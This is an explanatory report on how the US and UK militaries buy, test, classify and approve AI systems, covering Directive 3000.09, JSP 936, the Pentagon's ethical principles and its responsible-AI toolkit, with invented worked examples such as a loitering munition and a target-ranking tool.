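# Military AI incident reporting and responsible-AI testing in defence procurement

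## How armed forces buy AI and who checks it

Defence ministries use AI testing and incident reporting to find out whether a system works, decide whether their forces may use it, and learn about failures afterwards. Armed forces now buy AI for tasks from summarising documents to selecting targets. Much of it comes from commercial suppliers, so much of the checking happens during the purchase, through contract terms and tests before a system enters service. Ministries call their aim "responsible AI", which means building, buying and using AI according to stated ethical principles. An AI incident is an event in which a system causes unintended harm, goes outside its approved limits or fails badly.

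The United States has published the most about how its armed forces buy and check AI. Its defence ministry is the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD), the main comparison, has its own principles and approval rules.

### Three kinds of system

The Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a hub for generative AI, in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. It is office software that drafts and summarises text, and the person who asked for a draft can usually correct a mistake before anyone relies on it.

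Decision-support systems analyse, rank or recommend while a person makes the decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses computer vision in the Maven programme to search imagery for potential targets, which people then assess (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). The related Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, brings intelligence and battlefield information together for commanders (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). An error in such a system can lead to an attack on the wrong place, even though a person approved it.

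An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. For example, the Phalanx gun on American and British warships detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles when in automatic mode. Phalanx is decades older than today's machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous without a model that learned from data. The case for such weapons is their speed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) argues that a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that open fire faster than a human could react.

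The same British document states that the UK has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and does not intend to develop them. The MOD defines these as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It accepts setting a system's operating limits in advance as one form of involvement, so a gun that fires by itself within limits set by its crew may not count as fully autonomous.

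### The steps of a purchase

A purchase normally begins with a requirement, a statement of what the forces need, which a military service usually writes. Where several services have an interest, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a body of senior officers, has long had a say, though the annual defence law for 2026 significantly changed its role, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*. Lawmakers have asked for a report comparing at least three requirements from the old process with three from the new one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Sets Guardrails for Pentagon Acquisition Reforms*. Congress also passes two annual laws that deal with procurement. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets defence policy and the defence appropriations act provides the funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

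With AI, agencies sometimes set the requirement late or not at all. GAO found suppliers offering AI features that no agency had asked for, such as a chatbot in a package for tracking building maintenance. The Department of Defense first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables, and began adding performance measures to the follow-on contracts.

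The programme manager, who is responsible for cost, schedule and performance, runs the purchase, and a contracting officer signs the contract. Most contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The department can also use "other transaction agreements", which are largely exempt from that regulation and suit companies that rarely sell to government. In July 2025 it awarded such agreements, with ceilings of $200 million, to four leading AI companies. GAO had earlier found that agreements of this type risk reducing accountability and transparency. Suppliers also have their own terms, and in February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a public dispute over contract terms. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites the dispute as a sign that events are moving faster than Congress's deadlines.

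During development, the supplier builds or adapts the system under the programme manager's supervision. According to the Congressional Research Service, hardware programmes pass three formal gates: Milestone A starts work on maturing the technology, Milestone B starts engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C starts production and deployment. Software has a separate route, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has required the department's components to treat as the preferred one since March 2025.

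Testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, the supplier and the government measure how the design performs and give the results to the engineers. In operational testing, the government examines whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that the services' test organisations and the programmes do the testing, while two Pentagon offices supervise it. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering supervises developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) supervises operational testing. DOT&E is independent of the buyers, and by law it must approve the operational test plans of all major programmes.

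That supervision is shrinking. In May 2025 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told DOT&E to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by statute, and to cut its civilian staff. In November the U.S. Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* endorsed returning oversight of most programmes to the services, on the grounds that the department needs fewer test managers and more testers. In January 2026 Hegseth said the department would treat barriers in test and evaluation as "operational risks". The U.S. Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he had also set up a team that can waive any requirement not in statute.

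This may not save much time. GAO has found that tests often only reveal problems that began earlier, with optimistic assumptions about cost, schedule and performance, although programmes frequently blame testing for their delays. GAO drafted that analysis before the November changes and did not assess them.

Then someone has to approve the system for use. For software on a military network, an authorising official grants an "authority to operate", which is mainly a judgement about security. For equipment, power is moving to portfolio acquisition executives, officials who each run a group of related programmes and can shift resources and adjust requirements between them. An Army policy of July 2026 lets these executives decide whether to release equipment to troops, according to *Cameron Stanley Emerges as Top Candidate for Pentagon CDAO Role* (Edwards, 2026). The same executive can therefore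 be responsible both for delivering a system on time and for declaring it ready. Autonomous weapons need further approval from senior officials under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Once a system is in service, the commander decides when and where to use it.

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, a named person decides whether to accept an AI system. This "duty holder", the official who answers for activities that could endanger life, should not accept a system unless satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to its risks. The ministry also reviews every new weapon for compliance with international law, as Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires.

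Updates come last and, for AI, continue throughout the system's life. GAO describes the life cycle of an AI system as design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring, phases that repeat and need not come in that order. The programme manager has to return to testing for each new version of a model, this time while troops are already using the system.

### Why AI strains the process

The American procurement process developed around ships, aircraft and vehicles. GAO calculated in June 2025 that the expected time to deliver a first capability averaged about 12 years across 79 major weapon programmes, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Army officials on Project Linchpin, which supplies AI infrastructure and testing services, told GAO that the usual pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance does not fit AI at all.

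Machine-learning models are difficult to test partly because they infer their own rules from examples, whereas engineers can inspect a gun barrel against a drawing. A good test result therefore carries over to the field only as far as the test data resemble conditions there. In the clearest example from GAO's study, which is civilian, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that assessed disaster damage from aerial images. Staff found that it struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. Maven's models also interpret overhead imagery and could have the same problem, since wars seldom take place where the training data were collected.

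Such errors are easy to miss because a model that has misread a building returns an answer in the same form as a correct one. Performance can also decline over time even if nobody changes the software, a problem that engineers call model drift. A supplier's update may fix one weakness and introduce another. To deal with this, the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, repeatedly runs leading models through the same tests and compares the results. It cannot adopt a standard set of tests because, as officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO, well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist.

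Suppliers hold much of the evidence that would settle doubts about their systems. A buyer who did not secure rights to data in the contract may be unable to examine or share it later. For this reason, FEMA could not share its damage model's outputs with state and federal partners. Maven's officials held a two-day meeting on data rights with lawyers and contracting staff, and still reported that they needed more training. Government-wide guidance from April 2025 recommends that agencies evaluate AI independently, using data that the supplier cannot see and that resemble real use as closely as possible. Few offices have the specialists to do this well. All five agencies in GAO's study reported limited access to data scientists and software engineers.

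Price is another source of pressure in procurement. The Army rejected proposals to license targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million annually.

GAO examined only 13 purchases, four of them military, and warns that the sample does not support general conclusions. The interviews are stronger evidence, since officials at all five agencies confirmed the same difficulties. None of the four agencies whose purchases GAO examined had a policy requiring staff to collect lessons from AI purchases, so new programmes were liable to repeat earlier mistakes. The Department of Defense accepted GAO's recommendation to introduce such a requirement.

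### The ethical principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in both combat and non-combat work. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* gives them as follows, in shortened form:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
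- Traceable: relevant personnel understand the technology, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

Britain followed in June 2022 with five of its own:

- Human-centricity: those in charge assess a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life.
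- Responsibility: a human is clearly accountable for outcomes, with defined means of control.
- Understanding: the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough for their role.
- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible act in advance against unexpected or unintended biases and harms.
- Reliability: the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The Pentagon's bias testing grew out of its Equitable principle. The nearest British equivalent, bias and harm mitigation, is broader because it covers both discrimination and military harm from unpredictable behaviour. Neither principle sets a numerical limit on acceptable bias.

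### The institutions

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is responsible for putting the American principles into practice. It became fully operational on 1 June 2022, when it absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and several data offices (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s AI, data office fully operational as leadership posts filled*). It also wrote a responsible-AI toolkit for project teams.

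CDAO's standing has since fallen. It reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when a memo placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting deputy head, disagreed, and said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office move much more quickly. Both may be right, since an office can deliver its own software faster while losing the rank it needs to delay other offices' software.

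In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told agencies to replace "AI" with "SI". Existing AI regulations did not change. The office's new website names only two of its leaders, and spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was directing the Maven Smart System.

The MOD's 2022 policy made the ministry's second most senior civil servant responsible for AI ethics, with an accountable officer in each major part of the organisation. The same civil servant also chaired an ethics panel of ministry staff and experts from universities, industry and civil society, which could only advise. The Defence Safety Authority sets and enforces safety rules, and its accident investigators may examine accidents that involve AI.

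Legislatures oversee military AI from outside the defence ministries. In Congress, the House and Senate Armed Services Committees write the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and the Appropriations Committees handle the money. Congress can use the NDAA to impose duties on the department directly. The 2026 act requires it to build a common framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and compliance with its ethical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In Westminster, the House of Commons Defence Committee examines the MOD's policy and spending, and the House of Lords appointed a temporary committee on AI in weapon systems in 2023. British committees take evidence and make recommendations, to which the government replies, but they cannot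 impose a duty on the ministry.

### Main events, 2020 to 2026

- February 2020: The Department of Defense adopts its ethical principles.
- December 2021: The deputy secretary of defense orders the creation of CDAO.
- June 2022: CDAO reaches full operation. Britain publishes its principles and its Defence AI Strategy.
- January 2023: The Pentagon revises Directive 3000.09.
- November 2023: CDAO releases its responsible-AI toolkit.
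- December 2023: The Lords committee reports on AI in weapon systems.
- November 2024: The MOD publishes JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI.
- May 2025: The Secretary of Defense orders cuts at DOT&E.
- August 2025: CDAO moves under Research and Engineering.
- November 2025: The Pentagon announces its overhaul of weapons buying.
- December 2025: The NDAA for fiscal year 2026 becomes law.
- January 2026: Hegseth issues an AI strategy that puts speed first.
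- February 2026: The Pentagon and Anthropic clash over contract terms.
- April 2026: GAO publishes its study of AI purchases.
- July 2026: The Army gives portfolio executives the decision to release equipment.
- November 2026: CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office.

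## Classifying a system and finding who must approve it

Before anyone can approve a military AI system, the programme manager has to establish which rules apply to it. American rules start with whether the system is a weapon and how much it does without human involvement, while British rules start with whether it contains AI and how much harm it could do. The difference matters most for software that helps to choose targets but is not itself a weapon.

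### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It sets requirements for the design and testing of weapons with autonomous functions, and some of those weapons need approval from senior officials. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented it, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon and was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

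The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons from design to use in combat, whether or not they are lethal. It excludes mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, and unarmed vehicles, such as surveillance drones that fly themselves. It also excludes cyber capabilities, which have their own policies, as Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023).

The last and broadest exclusion covers autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The directive refers readers to the department's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", which the dictionary has long defined as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and services they need to work. A lawyer could argue that targeting software is "related equipment", but a programme office could just as easily argue that software serving many different weapons isn't part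 of any of those weapon systems.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous

For systems that are weapons, the classification depends on who selects the target. The directive has three definitions:

- An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets by itself once activated.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system does the same, but its operator can step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
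- A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

An operator-supervised weapon still counts as autonomous, because it will fire if the operator does nothing.

A "specific target group" means particular objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of target, such as a model of tank. An operator who sends a missile against the four tanks on a certain ridge is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator sends it to attack any tank of a given model that it finds, the weapon is autonomous, even if the missile and its recognition software are the same.

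Semi-autonomous weapons can still perform many tasks by themselves, including finding, tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to the operator, prioritizing selected targets, deciding when to fire and homing in. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, when nobody is controlling them. For those missiles, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will detect only the targets the operator chose, so the classification depends on how crews use the missile as well as on its design.

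The wording leaves some room for choice in how to classify a system. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if its makers *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A munition with dormant target-selection software could seem to meet both definitions. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, more than ten years after the Pentagon first defined the term.

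The service that owns the weapon normally makes the first decision about its category. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a group of Pentagon officials including representatives from CDAO and DOT&E, whether a weapon needs senior approval. The directive also requires acquisition guidance to make programmes document any finding that a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. The working group has no stated duty to check those findings.

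### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon that has no exemption needs approval twice. Three officials must agree each time.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
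| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels" of it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, training and doctrine allow it |
| Preventing failures | The design minimises failures and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
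| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

At the development stage, the officials must also confirm that the weapon will keep its attacks within the period and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. If the weapon uses AI, both reviews cover whether it is consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles.

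Formal development begins at Milestone B for a major programme and after the preliminary design review for others, so laboratory work and early prototypes need no senior approval. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use through any purchasing route, so a service needs the second review before sending a weapon to war, even if it calls the weapon a prototype.

The directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment". A fixed rule would be hard to write, since the crew of a ship's gun may have seconds to act and the planner of an air strike may have days. But without a definition, reviewers have no minimum to enforce, and later officials could, without changing the policy, approve a system their predecessors refused.

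Approval covers the weapon as reviewed. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from the approved ones. This is harder to judge for a machine-learning model that engineers retrain every few weeks than for a new airframe, because many small changes can add up to a substantial one and the directive sets no threshold.

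### Exemptions, the waiver and the missing update

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only objects;
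- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

The Phalanx gun on a crewed warship fits the exemption for local defence because its targets are missiles and the crew can stop it. Exempt weapons must still pass the directive's tests and get the ordinary approvals for new equipment. A commander needs senior approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who would otherwise conduct it. The directive does not define "urgent" or specify how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the senior approvals and their associated checks, but the separate duties to test the weapon and have lawyers review it remain. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on the waiver policy among the AI measures in the 2026 NDAA.

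Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked a Pentagon official about this in January 2023, the official would not comment on individual weapons. The absence of known reviews has at least three possible explanations: few such weapons had reached formal development, the reviews were secret, or the services had designed their weapons to qualify for an exemption. Only the last would mean the policy had shaped what the services built.

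The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline for the update was 3 September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, which relays a Washington Post report.

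The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers" to adoption, but also for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, so it leaves open whether the update will loosen the review. Hegseth gave a clearer instruction in January, when he ordered a policy under which suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* took this to imply a reassessment of earlier restraints. Meanwhile, as the article's title indicates, a Senate committee has approved its own rules.

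### Britain's JSP 936

The MOD's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) is an internal rulebook that binds the ministry's civil servants as well as the Navy, Army and Air Force, and applies to suppliers through their contracts. JSP 936 covers all AI, from office software to weapons.

Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for whether its AI work follows the five British principles. The people who already have authority over safety, security and spending keep it. A duty holder must still accept the system's risks, and a new weapon still needs its Article 36 review.

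The project team must carry out an ethical risk assessment that considers whom the system could affect, how serious the harm could be and how the team could prevent it. The team returns to these questions as the project develops. The result determines how senior the approver must be. Managers close to the project can approve minor risks, while serious ones go up through the organisation towards the ministry's head office.

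The British route is less predictable than the American one. A reader of Directive 3000.09 can usually work out whether a weapon needs approval from three named officials. Under JSP 936, the route depends on a judgement about risk, and the people who want the project to proceed make that judgement first. If they rate the risk too low, the decision stays with them unless the senior officer notices.

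### NATO, India and Australia

NATO, India and Australia have concentrated on principles and methods of assessment more than on who must approve a weapon. NATO's AI strategy, which allied defence ministers adopted in 2021 and the alliance revised in 2024, has six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness, governability and bias mitigation. Members apply them through national procedures. India's Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence framework, which the Chief of Defence Staff launched in October 2024, gives its armed forces five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), from the Defence Science and Technology Group, is more practical, with a checklist, a risk matrix and, for larger programmes, a plan in which the supplier explains how it will handle legal and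 ethical risks. The document is a research report and does not represent official policy.

### A loitering munition under both sets of rules

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds something to attack. It can fly for an hour, and its camera feeds a model that recognises armoured vehicles.

In the simplest design, the munition sends video to an operator, who chooses a vehicle and confirms the attack. The munition then steers itself into that vehicle. Because a person selected the target, this is a semi-autonomous weapon. It needs no senior review, but its programme manager must document the exemption and the Army must test it.

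Now suppose the Army adds a mode for places where the enemy jams radio links. The operator draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and tells the munition to attack any tank inside the box. "Any tank" is a type of target, so the munition is now an autonomous weapon. Giving the operator an abort button would make it operator-supervised but would not exempt it, because it attacks rather than defends. Keeping the original mode would not exempt it either, because the directive explicitly covers weapons that have both modes.

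The Army would have to take this version to the two under secretaries and the vice chairman before formal development. The three officials would want to know what the munition does when the hour runs out, and how its design handles a tractor that the model misclassifies as a tank. Before fielding, they would need test results and a completed legal review. If the Army had already fielded the simpler munition and then added the new mode through a software update, the update would need the same approvals, because it would turn an existing weapon into an autonomous one.

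In Britain, both versions would fall under JSP 936 because they contain a recognition model, and both would need an Article 36 review as new weapons. The autonomous mode should raise the assessed risk and therefore require more senior approval. The MOD's commitment not to develop fully autonomous weapons would also be relevant to this mode, although the operator's box and time limit could count as human involvement under the 2022 policy.

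### A tool that ranks targets

The second invented system combines drone video, satellite images and intercepted signals, and gives an officer a list of 50 buildings with a score for each. The officer picks from the list. The system has no warhead, so a different system, perhaps an aircraft or a rocket battery, carries out the attack.

Under the American rules, this tool can avoid senior review in two ways. Its programme manager can say that it is not a weapon system, which takes it outside the directive. If someone successfully argues that it is part of a weapon system, the officer's choice makes that system semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review. The first route also removes the directive's requirements on testing, controls and operator training.

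The result is odd, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly mentions pointing out possible targets and prioritizing selected ones. Software that does this inside a missile launcher has to meet the directive's standards, but it may not have to if it runs on a headquarters computer, even though it could influence far more attacks there.

The Pentagon describes its current AI tools in terms that keep them outside the senior review. An official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The department announced new AI tools for decision support and targeting the same day. Its targeting doctrine, revised in April without telling the public, describes future systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". Such a system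 would fit the directive's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if those actions included attacks, but not while an officer approves each target.

Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the number of recommendations one person may approve. A system is therefore classified the same way whether the officer accepts every item on a list or investigates each building. According to RTVI, American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. A single officer checking all of them without a break would have had about a minute and a half for each, though more officers sharing the work would have had longer.

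Other American duties still apply to the ranking tool, but they are weaker. The ethical principles cover all the department's AI, and the responsible-AI toolkit is voluntary. A 2021 memo also sets out six tenets for responsible AI. GAO examined these in October 2026 by surveying officials on 10 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the 10 said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. The survey suggests that teams do not treat the tenets as binding, although some of the projects were at an early stage and 10 is a small sample from more than 300.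 The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its 10 posts.

Britain would require an ethical risk assessment of the tool, which the American system does not. JSP 936 applies to the tool as AI, and a competent assessment would rate its risk as serious because its mistakes could kill people. As in the United States, the tool might not need a legal review as a weapon. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers can disagree about whether a ranked list is a means of warfare.

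A draft text at UN talks on autonomous weapons would have required a person to check targets selected by AI before an attack. American and Russian diplomats had that provision removed at the September 2026 session in Geneva, according to RTVI.

### Autonomy or consequence

Classifying by autonomy has practical advantages. Engineers can usually tell early in a project whether a weapon will select its own targets, without having to predict a war. The test also focuses attention on weapons that leave nobody able to correct a mistake. Three senior officials could not review each of the Pentagon's 300-odd AI projects twice, and trying to do so would probably leave them less time for the most dangerous ones.

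The American test already takes some account of consequences. Its exemptions distinguish defence from attack, objects from people and non-lethal force from lethal, so the drafters evidently did not think that autonomy alone showed how much scrutiny a weapon needed. However, they considered consequences only when exempting autonomous weapons with limited effects. The test never brings in a less autonomous system because its effects are severe.

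One proposed remedy is to extend the definition to software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, even though the decision to attack increasingly lies in the software that directs it. The proposed definition would cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs on a server. Its proponents want the United States to adopt autonomy faster.

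Their definition would cover command software that assigns targets to drones by itself, but not the ranking tool, because an officer still intervenes between the list and the attack. CSIS also says the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That test is much broader and closer to classification by consequence, and it would probably include the ranking tool.

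Classifying systems by consequence is also difficult, because a general-purpose model may summarise emails in one office and help to plan air strikes in another. Officials would have to classify each use and watch for new ones. Harm is also easier to misstate than who selects a target, and project teams have reason to understate it because a lighter category saves time. In September 2026, Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than 10 days once lawyers have the information they need, and that counter-drone systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, should not face extensive review (ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). The lighter review is sensible for a passive sensor, but it also gives teams more reason to label a system "not a weapon".

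The consequences of a system's errors are still a better test than its autonomy for deciding whether it needs outside scrutiny, because misidentifying a building is just as dangerous when an officer has approved the attack. Autonomy is more useful when reviewers then decide how much evidence to demand about how the weapon behaves without a person. The Pentagon could use both tests by keeping its present review for autonomous weapons and adding a smaller one for software that recommends targets for lethal attack. The second review would need to examine how long officers spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one, because the only argument for exempting this software is that a person makes the decision.

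## Working through the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit

The Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit is a set of questions that a project team answers about its AI system, with a list of software tools to help. CDAO announced it on 14 November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023). Any project that involves AI can use it, including the targeting software that does not require senior review under Directive 3000.09. The toolkit is meant to turn the five ethical principles into tasks and measurements for a particular system.

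CDAO drew on worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with commercial technology firms, and on a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls the 2023 release a "minimum viable product", a developers' term for a first version just good enough to use and improve.

### How the questions are organised

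The questions cover seven stages of a system's life: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, deployment, and use. CDAO also groups the questions into six activities whose initials spell SHIELD: Set Foundations, Hone Operationalizations, Improve & Innovate, Evaluate Progress, Log for Traceability, and Detect via Continuous Monitoring. Teams work through the activities roughly in that order but return to some of them several times.

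Labels on each question show who does the work, who is accountable and gives final approval, and who supports, advises or only needs to know. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), a briefing by the toolkit's chief architect and a naval officer, lists nearly 20 roles, from mission commander to data steward, and notes that one person may hold several. A data scientist can filter the questions to see only those for data scientists.

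Some questions are labelled "gate", meaning that the team should deal with them before moving to the next stage. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* leaves each project team to define its own gates where necessary, including the measures and thresholds, because the team has the expertise. The same team can therefore set the thresholds and decide whether it has met them.

In this invented example, an Army office wants software that predicts which trucks' gearboxes will fail in the next 30 days, so that mechanics can act before a truck breaks down. The fleet has 1,000 trucks, and about 40 gearboxes fail each month. A supplier will train the model on sensor readings and repair records.

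### Set Foundations

The team starts by looking for lessons from similar projects, including in incident repositories. It then has to explain what the system is for and who will answer for it. The questions in CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* include these, in shortened form:

- Which laws, policies and ethical frameworks apply, and why?
- Which senior officials are accountable for the ethical, legal and safety risks?
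- What is the root cause of the problem?
- What are the limits of the system's intended use?
- How will anyone notice misuse?
- How much direct human control does the deployed system need?

For the trucks, the programme manager would probably lead this work, with help from a lawyer, the mechanics and a commander whose unit depends on the fleet. The main document is a use-case analysis, which describes the task, the people involved and the limits on use.

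A good answer on human control would be: "The model flags trucks for inspection. A mechanic inspects each one before replacing anything. Nobody may treat the absence of a flag as proof that a truck is fit for a convoy." An empty answer would be: "The system will improve readiness and keep a human in the loop." Nobody could check the second answer, because it leaves out who the human is and what that person decides.

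### Hone Operationalizations: requirements and risks

"Operationalizing" a principle means deciding how to measure whether a system follows it. The team translates what the users need into what the software must do, then into a technical specification. For example, "fewer breakdowns on convoys" becomes "flag gearboxes likely to fail within 30 days", then "find at least 36 of every 40 failures".

The next step is to analyse possible harms. CDAO asks for a very broad search that covers effects on society, the environment and allied countries, as well as uses the system was not designed for. Much of this is irrelevant to gearboxes, but a commander might use the predictions to rank maintenance units by performance. Mechanics would then have a reason to record faults differently, which would spoil the data.

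The team rates the risks using the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), in which risk depends on likelihood and consequence. The team looks for social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability risks, and can rate them in words or numbers. It decides whether to avoid each risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or accept it, then rates the remaining, or residual, risk.

Suppose 30 of the trucks are in Alaska, and the training data contain few records from cold places. A team that rates likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies them might score the risk of missed failures there at 3 × 4 = 12. If mechanics in Alaska kept up their routine inspections, the likelihood of a breakdown might fall to 2 and the residual risk to 8. A frequent nuisance (5 × 1) gets the same score as a rare fatal accident (1 × 5), so the team should show both ratings, not just their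 product.

DAGR also covers connected systems, where, according to Johnson and Hanna, risk depends partly on how heavily one system relies on another. If a second model automatically orders spare gearboxes for every flagged truck, a burst of false alarms could use up the parts budget. The damage would be smaller if a supply clerk checked the orders. A team can decide which risks to treat first by using DAGR's hierarchy of data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and model operation.

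The team records each important risk in a "statement of concern", a note of one or two sentences with an estimated impact and likelihood. It also proposes a remedy and a way to track the priority. A statement can also describe an opportunity. The team returns to these statements at later stages of the assessment. CDAO lists them under Set Foundations in its general description but under Hone in its detailed questions.

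A useful statement for the trucks would be, "Few training records come from Alaska, so the model may miss failures there. The impact is high and the likelihood is medium. Report Alaska results separately and keep routine inspections." A statement such as "Data may contain bias; the team will monitor this" is too vague to test.

### Hone Operationalizations: measurements and data

The team now has to choose its metrics. CDAO asks how the team will detect errors, whether some types of error are worse than others, and how error rates differ between groups. The answers could change the design of the truck model considerably.

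Suppose the model flags 60 trucks and 30 of them would have failed. It has found 30 of the month's 40 failures and caused 30 unnecessary inspections. With a lower threshold, it might flag 120 trucks and find 36 failures, but cause 84 unnecessary inspections. If an inspection takes 20 minutes and a breakdown could strand a convoy, the lower threshold is probably better.

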